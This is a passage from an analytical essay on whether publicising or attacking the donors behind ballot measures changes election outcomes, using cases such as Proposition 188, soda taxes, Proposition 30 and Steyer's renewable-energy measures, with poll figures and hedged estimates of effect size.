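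Donors are selective too. After Berkeley passed a soda tax in 2014, KQED reported that an adviser to Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, had told reporters Bloomberg might help other cities but wanted to see "a strong, locally led effort". Campaigns with Bloomberg's money may therefore have been stronger than average from the start. Attacks on donors are also rarely the only ads in a campaign, because an opponent who can afford them can usually afford ads about the policy as well, and the election result reflects both.

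### Proposition 188

In January 1994, the tobacco company Philip Morris and a group of restaurant owners filed the California Uniform Tobacco Control Act, a ballot initiative that became Proposition 188. It would have set statewide limits on smoking but overturned about 300 local laws, many of them stricter.

The main study of the campaign, *The defeat of Philip Morris' 'California uniform tobacco control Act'* (Macdonald, Aguinaga and Glantz, 1997), is based on interviews and written records. It concludes that the tobacco companies nearly won by presenting the initiative as a health measure, and that public health groups defeated it by publicising who was behind it. Stanton Glantz was a prominent anti-smoking activist who took part in many of the events, but the companies' internal memos, quoted in the longer account *Tobacco War* (Glantz and Balbach, 2000), mostly support the same conclusion.

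Philip Morris campaigned through a committee called Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions. Its strategist planned 15 million pieces of mail and no television. The committee had an unlisted phone number and avoided public debates. It did not hide its sponsor completely, but *Prop. 188*, a Los Angeles Times editorial, complained that one mailer named Philip Morris only in very fine print.

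| 1994 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| June, tobacco industry poll | 43% | 43% |
| Mid-July, Field Poll | 52% | 38% |
| Mid-September, two polls | about even | about even |
| 8 November, actual vote | 29.3% | 70.7% |

In mid-October voters started to hear much more about the donors. The Public Media Center, a nonprofit advertising agency with money from health foundations, began running ads that took no position on the measure. The Los Angeles Times' *Ad War Escalates in Battle Over Proposition 188* describes a file folder in the ads with Philip Morris listed as the main donor on one side and the American Cancer Society on the other. The agency had budgeted up to $4 million. Strategists at American Tobacco had already warned that an effective $3 million campaign to publicise the sponsors would virtually doom the measure.

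The official opposition campaign, whose theme was "Stop Philip Morris", raised $1.3 million, while the tobacco companies spent $18.9 million, according to *Undermining Popular Government* (Aguinaga, Macdonald and colleagues, 1995). Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights complained to the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, that the yes ads gave only part of the committee's name. Many stations then added the full name, which mentioned Philip Morris and other tobacco companies, so the yes campaign's own ads told people who funded it.

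Most voters knew that tobacco interests were the biggest funders of Proposition 188. KFF's *Statewide Surveys of Californians on Public Attitudes Toward the Single Payer Ballot* (1994) reports a survey of 1,000 voters in which 77% had seen or heard ads in favour of the measure. Of those, 85% knew who its biggest funders were, so at least 65% of all voters surveyed knew.

Publicity about the donors can't explain the whole collapse in support for Proposition 188, because the measure had lost its 14-point lead before the October ads began. One likely reason for the early loss is that Governor Pete Wilson signed a ban on smoking in most workplaces on 21 July. Until then, Proposition 188 could seem to tighten smoking rules, but after the ban it would clearly relax them. Strategists at R. J. Reynolds, another tobacco company, expected the whole electorate to realign.

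The later fall in support is more consistent with an effect of the publicity. The Los Angeles Times reported that support dropped sharply after the neutral ads began airing, and in the industry's own tracking polls, voters tended to turn against the measure as they learned who sponsored it. But people who called the number in the neutral ads received the official voter guide, which explained what the measure would do. Former surgeon general C. Everett Koop also appeared in ads against the measure in the last week.

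An American Cancer Society poll early in the campaign found 70% against the initiative and 24% in favour, very close to the final result. But the pollsters told respondents in the question both that Philip Morris was behind the initiative and that it would weaken smoking restrictions and overturn local laws, so either fact could have produced the opposition.

Voters' stated reasons give limited evidence of how much the funding mattered. Of those who voted no, 38% said they wanted to protect smoke-free public places and 22% said they objected to the tobacco industry's sponsorship. Since 70.7% of voters voted no, those who objected to the sponsorship were about 15.6% of all voters (0.22 × 70.7). If all of them would otherwise have voted yes, Proposition 188 would still have lost, by about 55% to 45%.

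Some of those people would have voted no anyway, so 15.6 points overstates the effect. But it also leaves out anyone who learned about Philip Morris, looked into what the measure did, and then gave a different reason for voting no, as some may have. A reasonable guess is that publicity about the donors reduced support for the measure by 5 to 15 points. Even the low end is twice the 2.5 points estimated earlier for an attack with weeks of heavy television advertising.

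The effect was probably so large because learning the donor's name corrected voters' mistake about the measure. Even on election day, 17% of the people who voted yes did so because they thought it was an anti-smoking law. A voter who learned that Philip Morris was funding it could guess that it was not an anti-smoking law, just as voters in 1988 could judge insurance measures by what the insurers wanted.

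Tobacco money did the industry less harm in 2012, when California voted on Proposition 29, a $1-a-pack tax that would have paid for cancer research. California Healthline's *Field Poll Finds Voter Support for Tobacco Tax Increase Is Slipping* put the tobacco side's contributions at about $42.6 million, against nearly $9 million spent by supporters. According to the anti-smoking group ASH, the companies' ads suggested that the revenue would fund a large new bureaucracy. Supporters told voters who was behind the ads, but voters already knew that tobacco companies oppose tobacco taxes. The tax lost by less than half a point.

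### Soda taxes

Both sides in the soda-tax campaigns had donors their opponents could attack. The American Beverage Association, which represents soft drink makers, paid for most of the opposition, and Bloomberg paid for several of the campaigns in favour.

Berkeley approved a soda tax of one cent per ounce in November 2014 with about 75% of the vote. The industry spent $2.4 million against it and Bloomberg spent $657,000 in favour, about half of it on ads during the World Series, according to Food Safety News' *Berkeley Puts First Soda Tax on the Books* (2014). Supporters called their campaign Berkeley vs. Big Soda and made the industry's money a main theme. They calculated in one post that the industry had already spent $20 per voter. Only about 5,000 people voted no, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Berkeley’s soda tax a sweet victory* (2014), so the industry spent around $480 per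 no vote.

An industry spokesman instead attributed the defeat to Berkeley being nothing like mainstream America. This explanation is hard to dismiss, since the city is among the most liberal in the country.

San Francisco voted the same day on a tax of two cents per ounce. About 56% voted yes, but the measure needed two-thirds. Its supporters raised about $250,000, according to Route Fifty's *Will Berkeley's Soda Tax Pop Up in Other Cities and States?* (2014). The industry had spent $7.7 million there by late October, Michigan Public (2014) reported.

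*Soda tax debates in Berkeley and San Francisco* (Somji, Nixon and colleagues, 2016) found that 55% of the San Francisco campaign's tweets mentioned industry spending, compared with 42% of the Berkeley campaign's. In newspapers, criticism of the companies' conduct and spending was more common in coverage of Berkeley (37%) than of San Francisco (26%). Berkeley's campaign did better, but whether the attack on the industry was heavier there depends on whether you count tweets or newspaper articles. Comparing the two cities therefore can't settle whether the attacks helped.

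San Francisco came closer to a real test. The industry's committee called itself the Coalition for an Affordable City. English-language reporters usually explained that soda companies funded it, while the few articles in local Spanish-language newspapers never did. If Spanish speakers had voted against the tax at a higher rate, the missing information might have been the reason. But the industry also ran ads in Spanish about how much the tax would cost people on low incomes, so those voters also heard a different campaign.

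In 2016 San Francisco voted on a second soda tax, of one cent per ounce, which passed with 62%. The industry spent $19 million, while philanthropists and advocacy groups gave supporters $3.4 million in money and $6.1 million in other help, according to *The Untapped Power of Soda Taxes*. The result changed because the 2016 tax didn't earmark its revenue and so needed only a simple majority, which the 2014 tax had also won. The 2016 tax would have failed under the 2014 rule. Support rose by about 7 points, but the tax was half as large as in 2014 and supporters had far more money.

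Soda taxes also passed on the same day in Oakland with 61%, nearby Albany with 71% and Boulder, Colorado, with 54%. The industry mostly attacked the tax itself. It had raised $600,000 in Oakland early in the campaign, according to KQED's *Soda tax fundraising flat for now*, and its ads there described the measure as a tax on groceries. One advocate quoted in *Oakland's Sugar-Sweetened Beverage Tax* remembered getting a flyer about it roughly four days a week for three months. In Boulder, a local coalition of supporters, Healthy Boulder Kids, taught residents about sugary drinks before the vote. A local group like that gives opponents less reason to talk about distant donors, and it may win votes whether or not opponents attack those donors.

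Santa Fe, New Mexico, rejected a soda tax of two cents per ounce in May 2017, with 58% against. Bloomberg and the beverage industry each put in more than $1 million, and each side told voters to distrust the other's money. Among soda-tax votes, this defeat offers the best support for the view that attacks on Bloomberg work, because Santa Fe is a liberal city much like those that had approved one. But the tax was twice as high as Berkeley's and would have paid for preschool, not health programmes. Opposition was strongest in poorer neighbourhoods, where the cost mattered most.

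### The repeal in Cook County

Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, never held a popular vote on its soda tax. The county board passed the tax by a single vote in November 2016, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Cook County, Illinois Voters not Fooled by Soda Tax’s Empty Promises*. Eleven months later the board repealed it by 15 votes to 2, according to diaTribe's *Illinois' Cook County (Including Chicago) Votes to Repeal Tax on Sweetened Beverages*.

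A group led by Bloomberg spent around $10 million on ads defending the tax. Consumerist's *Chicago-Area Soda Tax Fails After Only A Few Months* (2017) repeats a *Chicago Tribune* claim that the ads turned some residents even more against it. If so, a donor's ads can help the other side. But the claim is second-hand and covers only some residents, and those who resented the ads may already have disliked the tax.

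People had many other reasons to dislike the tax. In *The Sweetened Beverage Tax in Cook County, Illinois*, Chriqui, Sansone and Powell (2020) investigated its failure through interviews and documents. According to Madsen's (2020) summary of their findings in *Sugar-Sweetened Beverage Taxes*, supporters never agreed on what the tax was for. They mentioned health, but the county mainly wanted to close a budget gap. Residents were tired of new taxes, and all three major area newspapers opposed this one. State law also kept the county from taxing distributors, so shops charged customers directly at the till. Madsen doesn't list resentment of Bloomberg among the reasons.

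Madsen also describes the supporters as outspent and out-organised, which is surprising given Bloomberg's $10 million. Timing may partly explain this. Lappé and Bronsing-Lazalde report in the *New York Times* that Jesús García, a county commissioner who backed the repeal, acknowledged that the industry had used its money to shape public opinion before supporters had a message.

Berkeley's attacks on Big Soda had helped, at most, to win a soda tax in one city, and the industry later stopped new ones throughout California without winning over voters. It backed a ballot measure that would have required a two-thirds vote for new local taxes, then offered to withdraw it if legislators blocked new soda taxes. Legislators agreed in 2018 to a ban lasting until 2031, as *Examining the Role and Strategies of Advocacy Coalitions in California's Statewide Sugar-Sweetened Beverage Tax Debate* describes.

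### Background checks in Nevada and Maine

In November 2016, Nevada and Maine voted on similar measures to require background checks for most private gun sales. Everytown for Gun Safety, a national group that Bloomberg co-founded and funds, was the main donor to the campaigns for both measures. The National Rifle Association (NRA) led the opposition, and supporters far outspent it in both states. Opponents in each state told voters that a New York billionaire was trying to write their gun laws.

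Nevada's measure passed with 50.5% of the vote, a margin of fewer than 10,000 votes out of about 1.1 million. Maine's failed with 48.2%. The two measures had the same donor, faced the same kind of attack and proposed nearly the same policy. Despite the opposite outcomes, their vote shares were only 2.3 points apart.

Differences between the states can easily explain a gap that small. Nevada's measure won a majority only in Clark County, which contains Las Vegas and most of the state's voters. Maine has no city of that size, and many more of its voters hunt. Opponents there warned that people would need a background check to lend a rifle to a friend.

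The attack may still have had an effect in both states. Hillary Clinton won just over 51% of the two-party presidential vote in each, so the measure ran about 1 point behind the Democratic candidate in Nevada and more than 3 points behind in Maine. Support was also far below the level in national polls, which usually find that over 80% of Americans favour background checks on private sales. The attack on Bloomberg is one of several possible reasons for that gap. Another is that people often agree with a policy in a poll and then vote against the detailed text of a law.

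If the attack reduced support by 2.5 points in each state, as estimated earlier for heavy television advertising, then without it Maine's measure would have passed with 50.7% and Nevada's would have received 53%. That is plausible, since voters in experiments penalise out-of-state money even when they know the policy. But measures with out-of-state funding could still pass in Maine that year. Voters approved all four other citizen initiatives on the ballot, including some that also had large out-of-state donors.

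Maine voted on guns again in 2025. This time a local group, the Maine Gun Safety Coalition, collected the signatures for a measure allowing courts to temporarily take guns from people judged dangerous. It passed with 63% of the vote. Local leadership may have made the campaign harder to attack, but a more obvious explanation for the result is that a gunman had killed 18 people in Lewiston in 2023.

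### Juul in San Francisco

In 2019 the e-cigarette maker Juul tried a strategy similar to Philip Morris's. San Francisco had voted to suspend sales of e-cigarettes that lacked federal approval. Juul put more than $11 million into the campaign for Proposition C, which offered new rules against youth vaping but would also have allowed sales to continue. Opponents, with Bloomberg as a major donor, attacked it as Juul's measure and pointed out that Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, owned about a third of Juul.

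Proposition C received 18% of the vote. Juul had stopped supporting it five weeks earlier, while newspapers across the country were reporting on an outbreak of lung injuries linked to vaping. Because the campaign had lost its donor and the outbreak had undermined its argument, nobody can say how much the attack on its funder contributed to the defeat.

An earlier vote gives some idea of how the measure might have done in calmer times. In June 2018, R. J. Reynolds spent nearly $12 million trying to persuade San Franciscans to overturn a ban on flavoured tobacco, and opponents attacked the company's role just as loudly. Its side won 32% of the vote. The 14-point difference between the two votes probably reflects the lung injuries and Juul's retreat. It can't come from exposing a tobacco company's money, because that happened both times.

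### Whether companies are easier targets than philanthropists

| Contest | Donors attacked | Result | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 188, California, 1994 | Tobacco companies | Failed, 29% yes | A new state law made it a step backwards |
| Proposition 29, California, 2012 | Tobacco companies | Failed, 49.8% yes | Ads about wasteful spending |
| Berkeley soda tax, 2014 | Beverage industry | Passed, 75% | Very liberal city |
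| San Francisco soda tax, 2014 | Beverage industry | Failed, 56% yes | Two-thirds requirement |
| San Francisco soda tax, 2016 | Beverage industry | Passed, 62% | Simple majority was enough |
| Oakland soda tax, 2016 | Beverage industry | Passed, 61% | Liberal city |
| Albany soda tax, 2016 | Beverage industry | Passed, 71% | Liberal city |
| Boulder soda tax, 2016 | Beverage industry | Passed, 54% | Local coalition |
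| Nevada background checks, 2016 | Bloomberg | Passed, 50.5% | Support around Las Vegas |
| Maine background checks, 2016 | Bloomberg | Failed, 48.2% yes | Hunters' objections |
| Santa Fe soda tax, 2017 | Bloomberg and beverage industry | Failed, 42% yes | High tax, cost to poorer residents |
| Cook County soda tax, 2017 | Bloomberg and beverage industry | Repealed, 15–2 | Unclear purpose, charge at the till |
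| San Francisco flavoured tobacco ban, 2018 | R. J. Reynolds | Passed, 68% | City already favoured tobacco control |
| Proposition C, San Francisco, 2019 | Juul | Failed, 18% yes | Lung injuries, Juul's withdrawal |

The companies' side lost eight of the 12 contests in which opponents attacked it, and Bloomberg's side lost three of four. These counts are weak evidence about which kind of donor is more vulnerable. Bloomberg's record would be even if one result had been different, and seven of the companies' eight defeats were in Boulder or the San Francisco Bay Area, where voters might have sided against them anyway.

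Bloomberg's record also looks better if it includes the places where opponents drew less attention to his involvement. He was a major funder of the winning side in Berkeley, in San Francisco and Oakland in 2016, in San Francisco's 2018 vote on flavoured tobacco, and in the campaign against Proposition C. Altogether, the side he funded won six of nine votes, so having a billionaire donor did not prevent a campaign from winning. Opponents may have attacked Bloomberg most where they expected the attack to work, which would make it look more effective than it was.

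There is still good reason to expect attacks on companies to work better in some campaigns, because voters can learn something about a measure from a company's interest in it. If soda makers spend millions to stop a soda tax, they presumably expect it to reduce sales, which is what its supporters want. Bloomberg had no comparable financial stake in soda or guns, so voters could learn from the attack only that he was rich and lived somewhere else. Those facts might annoy people, but they aren't evidence of what a tax or a background check would do.

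This advantage is smaller when voters already know the company's interest. It was largest for Proposition 188, which many people had misunderstood. It was probably close to zero for Proposition 29, because an attacker can reveal little about a company that openly opposes a tax on its own product.

Few of these contests were close enough for an ordinary attack to decide them. Adding 2.5 points to the side whose donor was attacked would have reversed only one popular vote in the table, Maine's.

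## Climate and energy ballot measures whose funders were attacked

The evidence for the 2022 attack on Lyft is better than for most attacks on campaign funders, because pollsters asked Californians about Proposition 30 just before Newsom's first television ad and again several weeks later.

### How Proposition 30 lost its lead

Proposition 30 would have added 1.75% to the state tax on income above $2 million a year. It would have raised an estimated $3.5 billion to $5 billion annually, mostly for electric vehicles and chargers, with a fifth for preventing and fighting wildfires. Environmental and transport groups began drafting it in early 2020. Lyft joined in late 2021, when the groups were looking for funders, according to Local News Matters.

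In mid-July 2022, 63% of likely voters supported the idea behind Proposition 30. Later that month, Governor Newsom and the California Teachers Association, the state's largest teachers' union, announced that they opposed it. Their joint statement, *Governor Newsom & California Teachers Announce Formal Opposition to Prop 30*, already accused a single corporation of devising the measure for its own benefit.

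Newsom's ad began running on 13 September. *The new face of No on 30* (Christopher 2022) reported that the no campaign planned to spend a "seven-figure" sum on it. Lyft responded the same day by putting another $10 million into the yes campaign, according to Bloomberg Government.

Two organisations polled likely voters repeatedly: the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), a nonpartisan research institute, and the University of California, Berkeley.

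| 2022 | Yes | No | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPIC, 2–11 September | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| Berkeley, 22–27 September | 49% | 37% | 14% |
| PPIC, 14–23 October | 41% | 52% | 7% |
| Berkeley, 25–31 October | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| Actual vote, 8 November | 42.4% | 57.6% | |

Support fell by 14 points between PPIC's *A Strong Majority Approve of Prop 1* (2022) and its October survey, PPIC (2022). Each poll had a margin of error of a little over 5 points, so the margin on the difference is about 7, and the true fall was probably between 7 and 21 points. In *Props. 1 (reproductive rights) and 31 (upholding ban on flavored tobacco) favored*, DiCamillo (2022) reported a 2-point fall for Berkeley, which is small enough to be chance.

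Timing explains part of the disagreement. Berkeley's first poll started nine days after the ad did (DiCamillo, 2022, *Tabulations from a late-September 2022 Poll of California Likely Voters*), so it would have missed any change of mind before then. But the two organisations still disagreed in late October, when PPIC's poll showed the measure 11 points behind and Berkeley's showed it 6 points ahead.

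PPIC's poll came much closer to the result than Berkeley's. Even if every undecided voter in Berkeley's last poll had voted no, Proposition 30 would have received 47%, nearly 5 points more than it did. Berkeley's data did show the measure losing 50% to 43% among people who had already voted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California gambling measures failing, millionaire tax for electric vehicles close*. A third late poll, reported in the USC Schwarzenegger Institute's *California Issues Poll 2022 Results* (2022), was further off. CalMatters' *Where do the voters stand* gives its result as 53% to 47% in favour, but the poll covered all registered voters, not just likely ones, and gave them no "don't know" option.

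A safer comparison is between the September polls and the official count in the California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote Summary Pages* (2022). On that basis, support fell by about 7 points from Berkeley's figure or 13 from PPIC's.

### How much of the fall came from Newsom's standing

PPIC found that support fell three times as much among people who approved of Newsom as among people who disapproved, according to KQED's *Why California's Eco-Friendly, Tax-the-Rich Electorate Killed Prop. 30* (2022). About 55% of likely voters approved of him in September. If everyone else disapproved, the overall fall of 14 points works out as a drop of 20 points among approvers and about 7 among disapprovers:

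**0.55 × 20 + 0.45 × 6.7 ≈ 14**

If the rest of the campaign would have lowered everyone's support by as much as it fell among people who disapproved of Newsom, his standing accounts for the other 7 points, or half the fall. This estimate is probably too high, because people who disapproved of Newsom had less support to lose. Many were Republicans, and only 15% of Republicans still backed the measure in October. Some who disapproved of him may also have warmed to the measure because he opposed it, which would hide part of the effect of the rest of the campaign.

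The no campaign's private polling also suggested that Newsom mattered. Christopher reports that respondents turned against the measure when they learned that the governor opposed it. A no campaign has good reason to release such a poll, since it makes the measure look likely to fail.

Research on governors is mixed, but it supports the idea that the messenger's popularity matters. Burnett and McCubbins (2013), in *Gaming Direct Democracy*, interviewed 615 people leaving polling places in San Diego in February 2008. Voters were deciding whether to let Native American casinos add slot machines, and Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger had urged them on television to vote yes. Almost 88% knew his position, but 17% knew how many machines the measures would allow. Among voters who knew his position, those who approved of his performance were about 30 points more likely to vote yes than those who disapproved.

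The study's regression for the first of the four measures implies these chances of a yes vote for an independent voter who knew little else about it:

| | Didn't know Schwarzenegger's position | Knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved of Schwarzenegger | 59% | 73% |
| Disapproved of Schwarzenegger | 72% | 43% |

His support seems to have put off more of his critics than it won over his admirers. But the left-hand column is based on only about 50 voters who were unaware of his support, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

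If Newsom's opposition had worked like this and nothing else had affected support, people who disapproved of him would have moved toward Proposition 30, but they moved away from it. Something other than his popularity must therefore have reduced support for the measure, and the charge against Lyft is one possible cause.

Other studies found weaker or less consistent effects. *Gubernatorial Endorsements and Ballot Measure Approval* (2021) reports survey experiments in which naming the governor as a supporter raised support for only one of three measures. *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common nor Wisdom* (Burnett and McCubbins, 2013) ran 15 tests of whether endorsements influenced votes on three measures and found a significant effect in seven. When an endorsement did have an effect, it sometimes changed the chance of a yes vote by as much as 50%.

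According to the second of these papers, people follow a messenger only if they believe that the messenger knows the subject and wants the same outcome as they do. A messenger can also earn trust by making a visible sacrifice. Newsom met these conditions unusually well. He had championed electric cars, was breaking with his own party, and gave more than $1.5 million from his re-election fund to the no campaign. Voters who cared about the climate could reasonably conclude that he had a good reason to oppose the measure.

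### How much came from the charge against Lyft

Newsom's standing and the charge against Lyft probably depended on each other. Newsom wanted to phase out petrol cars, so he needed a reason to oppose subsidies for electric ones, and Lyft's money gave him one. Climate-minded Democrats might have been harder to persuade if he had only complained that the tax was too high, and many of them might have ignored the charge if a Republican had made it.

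Lyft was also a good target because in 2020 it had helped fund Proposition 22, a successful measure that let ride-hailing companies treat drivers as contractors, and many unions and progressives still resented it. Grist's *How California's Initiative to Fund Electric Vehicles Went Terribly Wrong* (2022) quotes Matthew Rodriguez, the no campaign's manager, as saying the other side "never got around" Lyft's role. David McCuan, a political scientist who studies campaign spending, told Local News Matters that the phrase "the Lyft grift" worked because it was short and compelling, but neither he nor Rodriguez had data that isolated the attack's effect.

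Supporters could reply with facts. The money would have gone to state agencies, as the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom breaks from fellow Democrats and aligns with the enemy* (2022) pointed out, and one of the groups that designed the measure calculated that fewer than 2.5% of California's vehicles were on Lyft's platform. But this reply takes longer to explain than the accusation, and it concedes that Lyft had something to gain. Lyft also paid for most of the campaign, so spending more to spread the reply made the accusation more believable.

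The yes campaign also attacked its opponents' donors. CBS News quotes its complaint about "a handful of San Francisco billionaires" who did not want to pay their fair share. These donors, who included Netflix's Reed Hastings and the venture capitalist Michael Moritz, had a more direct interest than Lyft because they would have paid the tax themselves. Nothing suggests that this attack worked. Voters would already have expected some rich people to oppose a tax on the rich, and the yes campaign had no messenger as prominent as Newsom.

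### Teachers, late money and the usual decline

The California Teachers Association also had a policy objection. Schools normally receive about 41% of the state's general fund, but Proposition 30 would have reserved its revenue for vehicles and wildfires. The union feared this would make it harder to raise income taxes for schools later. It also made the charge against Lyft, so nobody can treat the teachers' opposition and the attack on the measure's funder as separate causes.

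The union made its largest donations, totaling $4.5 million, in the second half of October, when PPIC was finishing its last poll or had already finished it. This money explains little of the fall that PPIC measured, but it may have influenced people who decided in the final days.

Opponents raised less than $1 million through the end of August, but more than $14 million in October alone. Their total of at least $22.4 million was still less than half of the yes campaign's $48 million. The yes campaign raised only about $800,000 in October, so opponents may have had more ads on air when many people were filling in their ballots. The extra money mostly increased the number of voters who heard Newsom and the charge against Lyft, so it was as much a way of spreading the attack as a rival explanation for the result.

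Initiatives also tend to lose support as an election approaches. Mark Baldassare, PPIC's president, told Inside Climate News that any confusion makes it easy to vote no and that only about a third of initiatives pass (*California Climate Measure Fails After ‘Green’ Governor Opposed It*).

Other measures on the same ballot give a rough idea of how much support usually declines. Support for Proposition 27, which would have legalised online sports betting, fell from 34% to 26% between the same two PPIC polls. Subtracting that 8-point fall from Proposition 30's 14 leaves 6 points for causes specific to Proposition 30. But with polls of this size, the margin of error on that 6-point difference is at least about 10 points. Proposition 27 is also a poor baseline because its opponents spent heavily and attacked the gambling companies that paid for it.

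Nor does every measure decline. In Berkeley's polls, support for keeping a ban on flavoured tobacco went from 57% to 58% during October.

Some observers thought the governor had less influence on the result. Paul Mitchell, an election analyst, told KQED that the strange coalitions had confused people. The Democratic Party and Lyft were on one side, and Newsom, the Republican Party and the Chamber of Commerce were on the other. The Sierra Club stayed neutral because it worried that some of the wildfire money could pay for clear-cutting forests. High inflation may also have made any tax increase less appealing.

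A reasonable guess is that the charge against Lyft would have reduced support for Proposition 30 by 2 to 5 points if an ordinary spokesperson had made it on television, and that having Newsom make it roughly doubled the effect, to between 4 and 10 points. The measure fell 7.6 points short of a majority, so the attack decided the result only if its effect was toward the top of that range.

An inexpensive experiment could narrow the range. Researchers could show one group Newsom making the charge, a second group an unknown speaker making the same charge, and a third group Newsom opposing the measure without mentioning Lyft.

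### Tom Steyer in Arizona and Nevada

In November 2018 Arizona and Nevada voted on nearly identical state constitutional amendments that would have required utilities to get at least half their power from renewable sources by 2030. Tom Steyer, a billionaire former hedge fund manager from San Francisco, funded both campaigns through his group NextGen.

| | Arizona, Proposition 127 | Nevada, Question 6 |
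|---|---|---|
| Existing requirement | 15% by 2025 | 25% by 2025 |
| Supporters' spending | More than $23 million | About $10 million |
| Opponents' spending | At least $38 million | Almost none |
| Cost mentioned in the ballot question | Yes | No |
| Yes vote | 31% | 59% |

In Arizona, Steyer's group provided 95% of the yes campaign's money, according to Ballotpedia's *Arizona Proposition 127, Renewable Energy Standards Initiative (2018)*. The main opponent was Pinnacle West, which owns the state's largest electric utility, Arizona Public Service. It spent $37.9 million, according to Rose Law Group Reporter's *APS parent company spent $37.9M fighting clean-energy measure*. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nevada, Arizona Split on Renewable Energy* (2018) calls the Proposition 127 contest the most expensive ballot measure campaign in Arizona's history.

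The opponents' first ads called the people collecting signatures violent felons and Russian spies, according to pv magazine's *Duel in the desert* (2018). Later ads painted Steyer as an outsider out to harm Arizona taxpayers. The Morrison Institute's *Proposition 127*, a neutral university guide to the measure, also calls Steyer a "California billionaire", the phrase his critics used.

Attacking Proposition 127's funder as a Californian was partly an argument about policy. After the vote, the conservative Goldwater Institute, in *Arizona Voters Reject California-Style Energy Initiative* (2018), interpreted the result as a refusal to become like California, with its strict energy rules and high electricity bills. A voter who heard that a Californian was paying for the measure might have worried about their own bill as well as an outsider's influence.

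Opponents also argued against the measure itself. The utility's parent company argued that it could cost each customer up to $1,000 a year, KNAU reported. Arizona Public Service also claimed that the measure would force Palo Verde, a large nuclear plant near Phoenix, to close, according to Phoenix New Times' *Clean Energy Mandate Prop 127 Fails in Utility Victory*. Nobody could make that argument in Nevada, which has no nuclear power station.

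The ballot wording also differed. The office of Arizona's Republican attorney general, Mark Brnovich, added the phrase "irrespective of cost to consumers" to the description that voters read. Nevada's question described the same target with no reference to cost. Unlike an ad, the Arizona phrase was in front of everyone who read the question as they decided how to vote.

In Nevada, hardly anyone spent money telling voters that Steyer was funding Question 6. The main utility, NV Energy, did not campaign against it. The utility was fighting Question 3, a measure on the same ballot that would have ended its monopoly. Question 6 passed, but Nevada's rules required a second vote, and it passed again in 2020 with almost 58%.

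The 28-point gap between the states is far too large to be mainly due to partisanship. In 2016, Hillary Clinton's share of the two-party vote was only 3 points higher in Nevada than in Arizona.

The utility's campaign, the ballot wording and everything else that differed account for the remaining 25 points or so. The attack on Steyer probably lost Proposition 127 some of those points, since voters in Robinson's experiments penalised out-of-state money even when they knew the policy. But even if its effect was 5 points, twice the earlier estimate for heavy television advertising, the measure would have won only 36% without the attack.

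The pair is better evidence about what happens when nobody attacks a campaign. Steyer, a California billionaire, also funded the Nevada measure, and his donations were on the public record, yet it passed easily. Other measures with billionaire backing also did well that year, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *How did billionaire-backed ballot measures fare*. An unpopular kind of donor seems to do a campaign little harm unless opponents have the money and motive to draw attention to the donor.

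To measure the effect of the attack on Steyer's funding, researchers would need a comparison within Arizona, such as between cities where the utility's ads mentioned Steyer and similar cities where the ads discussed only electricity bills.

### Oil companies in California and Washington

In 2010 Steyer was on the side making this kind of attack. Proposition 23 would have suspended California's main climate law until unemployment fell to 5.5% or less for a full year. Unemployment was then above 12%, so the suspension could have lasted many years. Supporters called the measure the California Jobs Initiative. Most of their roughly $10 million came from oil companies, led by Valero and Tesoro, both based in Texas.

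Opponents of Proposition 23 centred their campaign on "Texas oil companies". Steyer gave $5 million and led the campaign with George Shultz, a Republican and Ronald Reagan's former secretary of state. Governor Schwarzenegger, who had signed the climate law, also attacked the oil companies. The measure lost with about 38% of the vote.

As with Philip Morris in 1994, the donors' identity corrected a misleading name, since the oil money suggested that Proposition 23 was about pollution rules rather than jobs. Voters may also have been paying attention, since 76% told PPIC in a survey after the election that they had followed news about that year's nine propositions fairly or very closely.

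The defeat has other good explanations. Opponents raised about three times as much as supporters, the climate law was popular, and the ballot label described the measure as suspending an air pollution law.

Attacks on oil money did not defeat Proposition 26, another measure on the same 2010 ballot. The measure made it harder for the state and local governments to impose certain fees, including fees on polluters. Chevron was among its largest donors, and opponents ran the ad about "big oil" that Lesenyie later showed to students. Proposition 26 passed with more than 52% of the vote, about 14 points more than Proposition 23 received. Voters learned less from the donors' names because the connection between oil companies and a rule about how to approve fees is hard to see. The campaign against Proposition 26 was also much smaller than the one against Proposition 23.

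In 2018, supporters of Washington State's Initiative 1631 told voters that out-of-state oil companies were trying to buy the election. The measure would have charged large polluters $15 per tonne of carbon dioxide from 2020, with yearly increases, and spent the money mainly on clean energy and other environmental projects. Oil companies, led by BP and Phillips 66, spent around $31 million against it, about twice what supporters spent. Governor Jay Inslee, one of the country's best-known climate politicians, backed the measure, but it failed with 43% of the vote.

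An October poll had put support at 50%, with 36% opposed, so support fell by about 7 points while supporters were attacking the oil companies. The attack might have prevented a larger fall, but it didn't outweigh the oil companies' warnings about fuel prices and exemptions for some big polluters.

An earlier vote suggests that neither side's money changed the result much. In 2016 Washington rejected a different carbon tax, Initiative 732, with about 41% in favour. Oil companies spent very little against it, so supporters had little oil money to attack. The later measure did only 2 to 3 points better. The comparison is rough, because the 2016 measure would have used its revenue to cut other taxes, and some environmental groups opposed it for that reason.

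### When large swings followed an attack

| Measure | Donor attacked | Donor's side | Donor's financial interest | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 23, California, 2010 | Valero, Tesoro | Yes | Direct | 38% |
| Proposition 127, Arizona, 2018 | Steyer | Yes | None obvious | 31% |
| Initiative 1631, Washington, 2018 | BP, Phillips 66 and others | No | Direct | 43% |
| Proposition 30, California, 2022 | Lyft | Yes | Indirect | 42% |

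Question 6 is missing from the table because its opponents barely campaigned. The "no" side won all four remaining contests, regardless of which side's donors were attacked.

This is probably because an attack on a yes campaign only has to create doubt, and voters in doubt tend to vote no. An attack on a no campaign has to persuade voters that the opponents' warnings are false or unimportant, and those voters must still like the proposal enough to vote for it. The attacks on California's billionaires in 2022 and on oil companies in Washington both faced this problem. The soda-tax campaigns in Berkeley and Oakland may have overcome it.

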